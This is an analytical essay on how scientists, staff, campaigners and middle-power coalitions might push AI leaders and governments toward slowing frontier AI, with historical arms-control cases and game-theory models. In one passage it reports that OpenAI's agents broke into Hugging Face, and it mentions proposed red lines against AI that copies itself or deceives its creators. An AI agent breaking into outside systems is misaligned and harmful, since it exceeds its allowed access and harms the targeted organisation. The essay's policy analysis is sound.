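Scientists, advisers and employees have often changed what leaders say about dangerous technologies, but they have changed leaders' decisions less often. The clearest cases are those where company staff could quit. Staff have used that leverage to end a military contract, but also to restore a dismissed chief executive. AI may soon do enough of their work to weaken that leverage.

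Personal access matters because so few people decide how fast frontier AI develops. Two presidents and the heads of perhaps ten companies could change its course within a week, and some of them respond to a phone call. In October 2025 Trump called off a planned federal operation in San Francisco and named Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Benioff of Salesforce among those who had phoned him about it.

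People also discount warnings from someone who always gives them. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a planned training run is dangerous. If a campaign group objects to 95 per cent of dangerous runs and 80 per cent of safe ones, its objection should raise the executive's estimate only to 23 per cent. If a colleague objects to 80 per cent of dangerous runs but only 10 per cent of safe ones, an objection from the colleague should raise it to 67 per cent, even though the colleague misses more of the dangerous runs.

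A leader can grant a meeting, repeat the warning in a speech and still carry on as before, so access, changed statements and changed decisions each need separate evidence.

### The Pugwash conferences

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The meeting became a yearly conference. Its organisers invited people as individuals, kept the discussions private and sent the conclusions to governments (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, 2018).

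Scientists at the September 1962 Pugwash conference changed the Soviet negotiating position on a nuclear test ban but did little to change the outcome, the partial test ban of 1963. Three American and three Soviet scientists at the conference proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground tests, according to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea within months. Washington regarded the boxes only as a supplement to inspections on the ground. It wanted at least eight inspections a year and thought three too few, so the two sides left underground testing out of the treaty. Supporters often credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the treaty, and British Pugwash (2025) claims that the 1962 meeting influenced it, but the treaty did not cover the tests that the black boxes were meant to detect.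 The physicist Frank von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, gives more weight to public alarm over radioactive fallout.

The case for Pugwash's influence is stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed each superpower only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. American scientists feared that missile defences would push the other side to build more warheads. They also thought that defences would reward whoever struck first, because a defence works better against retaliation that the first strike has weakened. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Rani, 2022) examines each step by which this argument could have reached the Kremlin. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings, according to two Americans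 who met him before and after. Soviet participants also had ties to Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders, though there is very little evidence of what they told these leaders.

Brezhnev may not have needed persuading. He wanted an arms-control success, and if his advisers had already concluded that missile defence would not work, he gave up little by agreeing to the treaty. Rani thinks this is about as likely as the alternative, in which the scientists' argument was crucial. So there is good evidence that Pugwash had access and changed minds, but the chance that it changed the decision is roughly even. Those odds are still attractive for the price, since the American branch of Pugwash estimated that it needed 50,000 dollars for 1963.

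In the United States, scientists needed help from the public. Von Hippel recalls that Congress began to listen to critics of missile defence after the army decided to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities and residents objected.

The strongest claims for Pugwash's influence come from people who took part in it. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet participant, listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from its proposals, according to slides from the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP). Kraft and colleagues more cautiously suggest that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly, but many of the files that could settle the matter are still secret.

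Influence also ran the other way. Communist governments sent official delegations, and some Western critics said that scientists who campaigned for arms control were unknowingly serving Soviet foreign policy. Pugwash broke with its first sponsor, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, because Americans had come to see him as pro-Soviet.

Scientists' personal ties had their most practical result in 1986. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, invited an American environmental group to verify the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. American seismologists set up instruments 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan, and a congressman displayed their first seismogram in the House of Representatives. President Reagan continued American tests, and Congress did not stop them until 1992. But the Soviet government had let foreigners monitor a test site from Soviet soil, after refusing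 the inspections that the United States had wanted in the early 1960s.

### Chinese and Western AI scientists

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The group has met five times, most recently in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

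At the Beijing meeting in 2024 it proposed "red lines", including a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice that September it asked states to require developers to show that their systems would not cross such lines. The Venice text, printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggests making market access depend on compliance. The London statement warned that groups with little technical skill could master some of the cyberattack methods used by states within a year.

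Some of these scientists have access to Chinese officials. On 24 July 2025 Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, met the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who was in the city for the dialogue and a large AI conference (Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025)). Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the conference that self-improving AI could escape control (*Special Edition*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China). At the April briefing Xi called for early-warning systems for AI risks, though his main theme was technological self-reliance.

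The dialogues have also changed other people's demands. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Hinton and Bengio signed, adopted both the phrase "red lines" and the ban on systems that copy themselves. No government is known to have put the scientists' red lines into law. Chen, meanwhile, benefited immediately from Hinton's visit, because a famous guest lent prestige to Shanghai's conference.

When Pugwash began, Soviet and American scientists also had almost no other way to discuss security with each other, whereas Chinese and American AI researchers read each other's papers online and meet at conferences. An unofficial dialogue is most useful on subjects that nobody publishes, such as how close a company is to automating its research. The people who know such things are employees of the developers, and few of them attend these dialogues.

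Another series of meetings may have done more to change official behaviour. Since 2019 Brookings and Tsinghua University have brought together experts on AI and national security. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that these meetings helped prepare official talks in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons in Lima. The timing is consistent with this claim, though the two governments might have talked anyway.

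### Advisers, clergy and hired politicians

Campaigners can also win over legislators one at a time. ControlAI, a campaign group, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The government had promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

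Religious leaders can reach politicians who would ignore a campaign group, but that access does not always change decisions. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, evangelical leaders with long-standing ties to Trump, told him in a letter that the country should build useful AI tools but not machines smarter than humans that nobody can control. That December Trump ordered his officials to challenge state laws on AI. Pope Francis also had no success when he asked the G7 leaders in person, in June 2024, to work towards a ban on autonomous weapons.

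Companies with something to sell have had more success with personal connections than safety advocates have. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July 2025, and within days the company announced that the US government would again license sales of its H20 chip to China. Trade talks with Beijing may also explain that decision, but no safety advocate can point to a similar meeting that was followed so soon by the policy change they wanted.

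Companies also hire people who already have access. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley Park summit as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. He said he would give the money to charity, and British rules barred him from lobbying the government until July 2026. In December 2025, OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to lead its work with foreign governments.

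A former minister hired as an adviser can explain a government's fears to a company's executives better than most outsiders can, and the executives may take the advice more seriously because they asked for it. But the company pays the adviser and chooses what the adviser sees. Serving officials who hope for a similar job also have a reason not to offend the company.

### What staff have achieved

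| What staff did | What leaders said | What leaders decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2018: about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and about a dozen resigned | Google pledged not to build AI for weapons | Google did not renew the contract; it dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| 2023: over 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman | The board agreed to negotiate | Altman returned within five days |
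| 2024: former OpenAI employees revealed that leavers had to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing their shares | Altman said he was embarrassed | OpenAI released them from the promise |
| February 2026: hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees asked for limits on military AI | Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits | OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon |
| July 2026: over 1,300 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with it | No decision clearly due to the letter |

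Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage. Staff got Google to end its contract, but the Pentagon went ahead with other suppliers. The first contract was small, so Google gave up little revenue by ending it. Google later became less tolerant of protest, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

OpenAI's staff had a far stronger threat in November 2023. Nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to leave over Sam Altman's dismissal, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the board risked losing the whole company. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, lost their seats. Both were known for their concern about AI safety. The case counts against the hope that staff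 will restrain a developer, because they overruled the board that was meant to restrain it.

Employees of rival companies can also coordinate. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that the February 2026 letter accused the Pentagon of dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in". The signatories wanted each company's staff to know the others' position. They could not stop OpenAI's management from making a deal, and they had not threatened to leave together if it did.

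### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such research.

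By early August 1,324 people had signed the letter, according to Willison (2026). They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, so outsiders can help bring insiders together.

The letter asks for the ability to slow down later, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrongly presents it as a demand to slow down now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this distinction is one reason so many people could sign. The distinction also makes the signatures hard to interpret. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thinks deliberate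 pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

OpenAI answered that the world may one day need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement, while Meta declined to comment. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, but Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced it to, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter may have made it easier for executives to call publicly for a slower pace in September. Washington and Beijing began official talks on AI that month, but the White House accord with developers did not address the speed of development.

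One signatory, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. The companies failed to conclude even this modest deal, although their leaders broadly agree about the danger.

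Signatories who run research departments say they need Washington's help to slow their own research because rivals would otherwise overtake them. This is plausible but also convenient, because a government scheme might hold back cheaper competitors. However, the scheme would have to restrain the signatories' own employers first, since those companies are at the frontier. The first 20 signatories listed all work for American companies or their affiliates. Chinese employees would take a much greater personal risk by signing a public appeal to their government, so staff pressure is likely to remain stronger in America than in China.

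### Resigning and speaking out

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that people disappointed by an organisation can leave or complain, and that a complaint carries more weight if they could credibly leave. An AI researcher who resigns over safety gains attention for a few days but gives up their say in what happens next, and the developer may replace them with someone less worried.

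Both responses occurred at Anthropic in September 2026. Jacob Coxon left and warned that people who build advanced AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who also worked there, backed him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about such warnings, and its spokesperson called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" (PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026)). Beijing had published a new version of its AI safety framework the day before, so the warnings can hardly have caused the framework.

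Resignations have worked better when they exposed something specific. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. The public could easily understand what was wrong with demanding such a promise, and OpenAI could stop demanding it without giving up much, which it soon did.

In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies not to punish people who raise concerns about risk. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking outside their companies (South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). California has since passed SB 53, which bars large developers from retaliating against employees who work on catastrophic risks and report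 a danger, and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Engineers in other departments have weaker protection under this law, even if they are the first to notice a problem.

### Will automated research weaken staff?

Staff have leverage because few people can do their work and rivals are eager to hire them. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed this.

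Suppose that losing 50 leading researchers would delay a developer's next model by three months and cost it $1 billion. If the researchers demand independent tests that cost $100 million, the developer should agree if refusing would raise the chance that they leave by more than 10 percentage points. If AI systems could do four fifths of the researchers' work, losing them might cost only $200 million, and refusing would have to raise that chance by more than 50 percentage points.

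As AI automates research, employees' leverage could rise before it collapses, because once AI can do all but a few steps, the people who do those steps can delay everything else. Automation would also leave fewer people who know what a developer is doing and could report it. Employees who want lasting safeguards would therefore do well to get them into contracts, company charters and law while managers still need their work.

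### Ethical limits

Private influence is easy to abuse because the public cannot see it. Someone who approaches an official or executive on behalf of a company, campaign or government should say so, and American law requires many people who lobby for foreign governments to register. Scientists who advise on AI and employees who sign open letters should disclose consulting fees and shares. Listeners need to know about a financial interest to judge how far to trust a warning, even though the interest does not make the warning false.

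A whistleblower should reveal enough to show the danger without publishing model weights or instructions for an attack. Friends and relatives of a decision-maker may speak up if they wish, but nobody should deceive them or pursue them at home.

Harassment and threats are wrong whatever the risk from AI, and they destroy the trust that personal influence depends on. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man who had been associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group said he was no longer involved and that it was committed to non-violence.

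## Could a coalition of middle powers force a halt?

A government that presses Washington by itself will face retaliation without allies. A late 2025 proposal from Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and the campaign group ControlAI calls for middle powers to band together and stop trading with any country that keeps trying to build superintelligence. The hope is that the coalition would grow until even the United States and China preferred to join. The plan is unlikely to work as designed, because the coalition would start with too little control over frontier AI and its members would be tempted to leave.

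### What middle powers stand to lose

According to one paper, a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction, a major war, or one superpower permanently dominating everyone else. A middle power can't win such a race or stop it alone. Its default option is to side with a superpower and hope that the winner will respect its sovereignty, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

Middle powers' interests differ from those of the United States. An American president who thinks the race carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and a 60 per cent chance of a safe American victory may decide to take the risk. An Indian or Dutch leader who accepts the same figures faces the same risk of extinction but has no prospect of a victory of their own. So a middle power could sensibly want a halt at a level of danger that a superpower would tolerate. This is the best reason to think that evidence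 could persuade Indian or Dutch leaders before it persuades American ones.

### From export controls to isolation

Members of the coalition would do the following.

1. They would limit their own AI development and let others check that they had. The authors leave most of these rules to other proposals, especially the American draft discussed below.
2. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services.
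3. If a non-member carried out more dangerous research, they would tighten the export controls, then impose sanctions on particular targets, then broad embargoes, and finally cut the country off from their economies altogether.
4. They would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.
5. They would take each of these steps together, so that the target could not single out one member for punishment.

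The trade restrictions have precedents. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside it.

The proposal tries to satisfy both halves of the inequality in the opening section. Members agree in advance which research triggers which penalty, which gives the target more reason to expect punishment if it refuses. The target can escape the penalties by joining.

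The agreement would take effect only once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a country could sign without giving up much or provoking anyone, and governments could find out how many others were willing to join.

### Who would have to sign

The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea should have a combined GDP of about $36 trillion in 2026, out of a world total of $128 trillion at market exchange rates. They would easily pass the GDP test, but they have less than half the population they would need.

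| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Would the agreement take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea | 28% | 9% | No |
| The same, plus India | 31% | 27% | Yes |
| The same without India, plus Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 32% | 21% | Yes |
| EU and India only | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | 7% | 3% | No |

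Adjusting GDP for price differences between countries gives poorer countries more weight but does not change these results. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives the euro area, Japan, Britain and Canada a combined 18.2 per cent of world GDP on this measure and 7.4 per cent of world population. Adding South Korea and the six EU members outside the euro would raise the GDP share to about 22 per cent.

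India is therefore close to indispensable. Without it, the rich countries would need other partners with roughly 900 million people in total, and several of the obvious candidates have ties to China. Brazil and Indonesia have joined China's AI organisation, WAICO, and Pakistan buys most of its imported weapons from China. India is wary of China, but it used the New Delhi summit to shift attention from AI's dangers to its benefits.

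Another problem with the threshold is that it measures GDP rather than control over the supply of AI chips. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could do more than anyone else to stop that supply, but together they have only 7 per cent of world GDP. The EU and India could bring the agreement into force without Taiwan or South Korea, in which case American developers would still get Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory.

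### The tipping argument

The paper predicts that the coalition will grow once it has started, because each new member adds to the trade that outsiders lose and so gives the next country more reason to join. Eventually the United States and China could each do great damage to the other by joining first, because the one left outside would lose trade with every other country.

Suppose the founders account for 25 per cent of world trade. Countries with another 15 per cent will join once the coalition reaches 25 per cent, countries with a further 20 per cent will join once it reaches 40, and the United States and China, with the remaining 40 per cent, will join once it reaches 60. The founders' decision then leads every other country to join. But if the countries with 20 per cent wait for the coalition to reach 45 per cent, it stops at 40 and neither superpower joins. A small difference in how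 cautious a few governments are decides whether the plan succeeds completely or stalls and leaves the founders to bear the burden.

### Why the Montreal Protocol tipped

The most encouraging precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They later stopped buying non-members' refrigerators and other goods that contained the gases. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this trade ban made joining worthwhile for each country once enough others had joined. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances, at first expanded its CFC production but joined in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

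The Montreal Protocol started from a much stronger position than a coalition of middle powers would. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption, so it included the main users from the start. The United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power, so an AI agreement that set the same two-thirds threshold for computing power could not take effect without it.

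The United States also had good reason to act alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country made the cuts, they would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, was developing substitutes it could sell. AI developers have no substitute for frontier AI that they could sell to the same customers.

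China and India, which cared less about the ozone layer than richer countries did, stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until they were offered money. In 1990 the treaty's richer members agreed to pay for poorer countries to switch to other chemicals, and China and India joined within two years. A coalition that needed India would probably have to make a similar offer, such as computing power for its hospitals and universities.

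Customs officers could also check whether a refrigerator contained CFCs. But members gave up on banning goods that were made using CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, because the ban would have been impractical. An AI coalition would constantly face this problem. It could block an American chatbot, but it could hardly identify every medicine or machine part designed using an American model.

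The largest difference between halting AI development and phasing out CFCs is what the last holdout stands to gain. A country that kept making CFCs after everyone else stopped could expect some extra business, but one that kept developing AI would have no competitors left in a race it believes could give it control of the future. Each new coalition member would therefore increase both the disadvantages of staying out and the temptation to do so.

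### A halt led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts with the United States and China, the two countries that the middle-power plan is meant to win over last. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. In their draft, the two countries are the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement, and each can veto the council's decisions.

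| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations | Banned |
| Training a model with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations | Banned |
| Running more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors provide | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
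| Research that brings superintelligence closer | Banned |

These limits are strict. The first is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, already exceeded it by a factor of about four.

The ban on research is meant to keep algorithms from improving so much that people could train dangerous models on unmonitored computers. Sixteen H100s working at half their maximum speed would need about four years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, so nobody could secretly train a banned model on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. But if algorithms kept getting three times more efficient every year, then after three years the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in under two months, and eventually people could train dangerous models on consumer computers.

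Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

However, not every country has to sign. In a separate essay, MIRI argues that a coalition including the United States, China and the countries that dominate the chip supply chain could deny outsiders the hardware for frontier AI. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out, and members would stop them from renting new ones remotely. Members would also forbid their citizens to help banned projects abroad, and would offer countries that joined access to computing power for safe uses. A country that wanted to leave would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters.

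This argument is sound up to a point, because the founders would have nearly all the computing power and most of the experts. MIRI accepts that a partial agreement leaves some risk, since it says a single reckless project could kill everyone. It cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as a model for dealing with countries that refuse to comply. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions, which shows that one determined country can succeed in defying such pressure.

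The draft would replace one form of dependence with another for middle powers. An Indian or French university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both Washington and Beijing. The council could admit other countries with particular leverage over AI, presumably including the Netherlands, but only if both founders agreed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government currently wants such an agreement, and suggest starting with transparency and building up to a halt in stages. The middle-power plan is meant to give both governments a reason to want an agreement. It presents the two proposals as complementary, with the coalition pressing both superpowers to accept rules like MIRI's.

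### Picking off members one at a time

The tipping argument also works in reverse, because Washington could offer to spare any member that left instead of fighting the whole coalition. Suppose American retaliation costs ten equal members 400 billion dollars a year, or 40 billion each, and Washington also offers any member that leaves access to its best models, worth 20 billion a year. Leaving is then worth 60 billion a year. If Washington kept the total punishment the same, the last five members would each lose 80 billion a year, so every departure would make the next more likely.

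A full trade war would also be lopsided. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea buy nearly half of American exports, but those sales are only about 5 per cent of American GDP. Canada's goods exports to the United States were about 18 per cent of its GDP in 2024.

All of these rich founders except Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, the four EU members outside NATO, also rely on American protection. An American president could privately ask Seoul or Warsaw whether it wanted to risk that protection. The EU is also vulnerable because any one of its 27 governments can veto sanctions. Hungary repeatedly delayed sanctions on Russia, and Washington would need to find only one government willing to do the same.

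Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, proposes a plan for middle powers that would benefit them more economically than a halt. They would keep supplying the United States with chips, support it diplomatically and host its data centres, in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. If Washington refused, they would turn to China. Forethought thinks that access alone might keep middle powers rich, because most of the factories, expertise and business relationships that make AI valuable are outside the United States. A leader who finds this plausible would see a halt as giving up a good deal.

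One of the people who proposed the coalition has conceded that the first version of the proposal did not deal with American pressure on individual members. He suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect, and argues that leaders who think they would lose their country's independence even in the best case would be hard to bribe. The penalties might keep members from leaving, but they would also discourage countries from signing. Relying on leaders' conviction is better, but no government of a middle power has publicly called for a halt even if it meant a trade war with the United States, and the coalition would need several such governments to start.

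Middle powers have struggled to act together even when it was much easier than forcing a halt would be. When China restricted imports of Australian coal in 2020, American and Canadian mines sold more of their coal to China. But the idea of a joint defence against economic coercion has become more popular. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to cooperate more closely against such coercion, as Ear to Asia's *How middle powers navigate economic pressure from the world's giants* (2026) recounts. Seven months earlier, his government had dropped its digital services tax under American pressure.

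Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, wants to turn this sentiment into an alliance. His foundation, the Alliance of Democracies, has published his plan for a "D7" with an "Economic Article 5", named after the NATO clause that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Its members would respond together when a great power coerced one of them. The plan includes the best part of the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, joint retaliation, but members wouldn't have to confront Washington over superintelligence. A member that required independent safety tests for AI would have less reason to fear coercion. Governments would also find this alliance much easier to join, because it would protect their trade whatever they thought about AI.

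### Leaders who would pay almost any price

Even a united coalition might fail if the leader of a superpower believed that superintelligence was close. Suppose an American president thinks that racing has a 20 per cent chance of securing a decisive advantage worth 100 trillion dollars, which gives the race an expected value of 20 trillion. Economic isolation would cost 3 trillion a year, about 9 per cent of American GDP, or 9 trillion over three years. That is less than the expected value of racing, so he would continue.

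But if the coalition's chip embargo also cut the chance of success to 8 per cent, racing would be worth only 8 trillion and he should stop. So the embargo would have to hold the programme back as well as hurt the economy. This is why the missing chipmakers matter so much and why, according to the paper, the plan gets harder with every year of delay. Once a country has enough chips, and AI systems that can do most of the research, outsiders will have less to withhold.

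The president might also be wrong about what victory is worth. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs behind a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence gave its owner decisive military power, a rival would have strong reasons to attack before it was built. The winner might also lose control of the system, or destroy its own democracy by concentrating power. Suppose the same president came to believe that one victory in four would end in loss of control, which he counted as a loss of 200 trillion. The race would then be worth 5 trillion on average, and isolation alone would be enough to stop him. A coalition would therefore have a better chance if someone had already convinced the superpowers' leaders that the danger was real.

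The authors accept that leaders close to superintelligence might endure even complete isolation. One of them replies that economic measures could still slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers got more serious about military deterrence. Economic measures would then only delay the programmes, and a halt would depend on military deterrence, the riskiest part of the plan.

### Would the campaign damage its own cause?

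Leicht thinks the plan honestly describes what it would take to stop the superpowers from outside, and that it proves this can't be done. In his view, it commits countries with very different politics to an all-or-nothing confrontation, with great rewards for defecting and no way to de-escalate.

The last point is only partly fair. A superpower can end the penalties by joining, and the red lines allow for several stages before full isolation. But the members would have no good way out once Washington had retaliated. A government that left would face the coalition's penalties for defecting, and one that stayed would have to keep escalating as the research became more dangerous.

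Leicht also expects the campaign to do harm even if no country adopts the plan. Governments with stretched budgets would distrust advisers who ask them to use their limited leverage on a global mission, and Americans would resent an attempt to restrict their economy without asking their voters. He wants safety advocates to spend their limited money and expertise on helping middle powers defend themselves against AI-enabled crime and cope with lost jobs and revenue. Advocates who earned trust this way could also help their countries become strong enough to influence AI development later.

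It is reasonable to argue that a halt serves a middle power's national interest if the alternatives are extinction and subjection, but this persuades only governments that already believe superintelligence is near. The evidence on reputational damage is mixed. ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians suggests that its ambitions did not lead them to shun it, although they backed binding rules and not an embargo. Most American adults already think AI is developing too fast, but foreign sanctions could turn this popular domestic cause into a question of patriotism. A president could then easily dismiss American supporters of a slowdown as allies of a hostile bloc. Leicht's warning therefore applies most strongly to public threats, and much less to countries that quietly prepare to support a slowdown Americans have chosen themselves.

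### Sabotage and self-defence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers would sabotage any rival that came close to dominance through AI, starting with cyberattacks on training runs and possibly ending with the bombing of data centres. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The middle-power plan relies on a similar threat as its last resort. Forethought suggests that allies could one day demand kill switches on American data centres, to use if Washington withdrew their access to AI.

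Threats to attack or sabotage AI projects are less stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can wait until someone attacks it and then strike back, but a country that feared superintelligence would have to strike first, on the basis of incomplete intelligence. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its owner is training or how close the research is to a breakthrough. A developer that expected sabotage would also have reason to hide its work, spread it over more sites and move faster.

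International law offers little support for the self-defence claim. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept it against an imminent attack, but the traditional test, which comes from an 1837 dispute, requires the need to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run that might prove dangerous next year does not meet that test. The coalition could not change this by writing its own definition of self-defence into a treaty, because the Charter overrides other treaties and the United States and China would not have signed the coalition's.

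Israel made a similar claim after it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that the bombing led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and secret weapons programme. Iraq was also far weaker than Israel's main ally, the United States. A European or Asian government that sabotaged an American data centre would be attacking its own protector, and one that sabotaged a Chinese data centre would immediately need American protection.

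## How could pressure lead to a slowdown that rivals would keep?

Rivals will keep to a slowdown if each would lose more than it gained by racing, and if each can see that the others are holding back. Outside pressure can help with both, but pressure on only one developer or country may let another take the lead.

### A race between two rivals

Suppose A and B each decide whether to race or slow down. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

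| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each rival does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose outsiders impose a penalty of 1.5 on anyone who races. A racer then gets 2.5 instead of 4 if its rival slows, and 0.5 instead of 2 if its rival also races. Slowing is now better in both cases, as it would be with any penalty above 1. But if the outsiders can penalise only A, A slows while B keeps racing, so A gets 1 and B gets 4.

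If winning the AI race brought military dominance, racing alone might be worth 10. The penalty would then have to exceed 7 to make A slow down when B does. With a penalty of 3 on each side, A would race if B slowed down (a payoff of 7 against 3) but slow down if B raced (1 against −1), so one side would probably slow down while the other raced alone. Moderate pressure on both sides could therefore have much the same result as pressure on only one.

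The timing of detection matters too. Suppose the rivals play this game every month, without outside penalties, and go back to racing for good once one catches the other cheating. Let *T* be the prize for racing alone, *k* the number of months before the other side notices, and *δ* the value of next month's result relative to this month's. Cheating does not pay if

$$\delta^k \ge \frac{T-3}{T-2}.$$

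If *δ* is 0.95 and the prize is 4, a slowdown can survive even if each side needs 13 months to catch the other. If the prize is 10, each side must catch the other within about two and a half months for the slowdown to survive.

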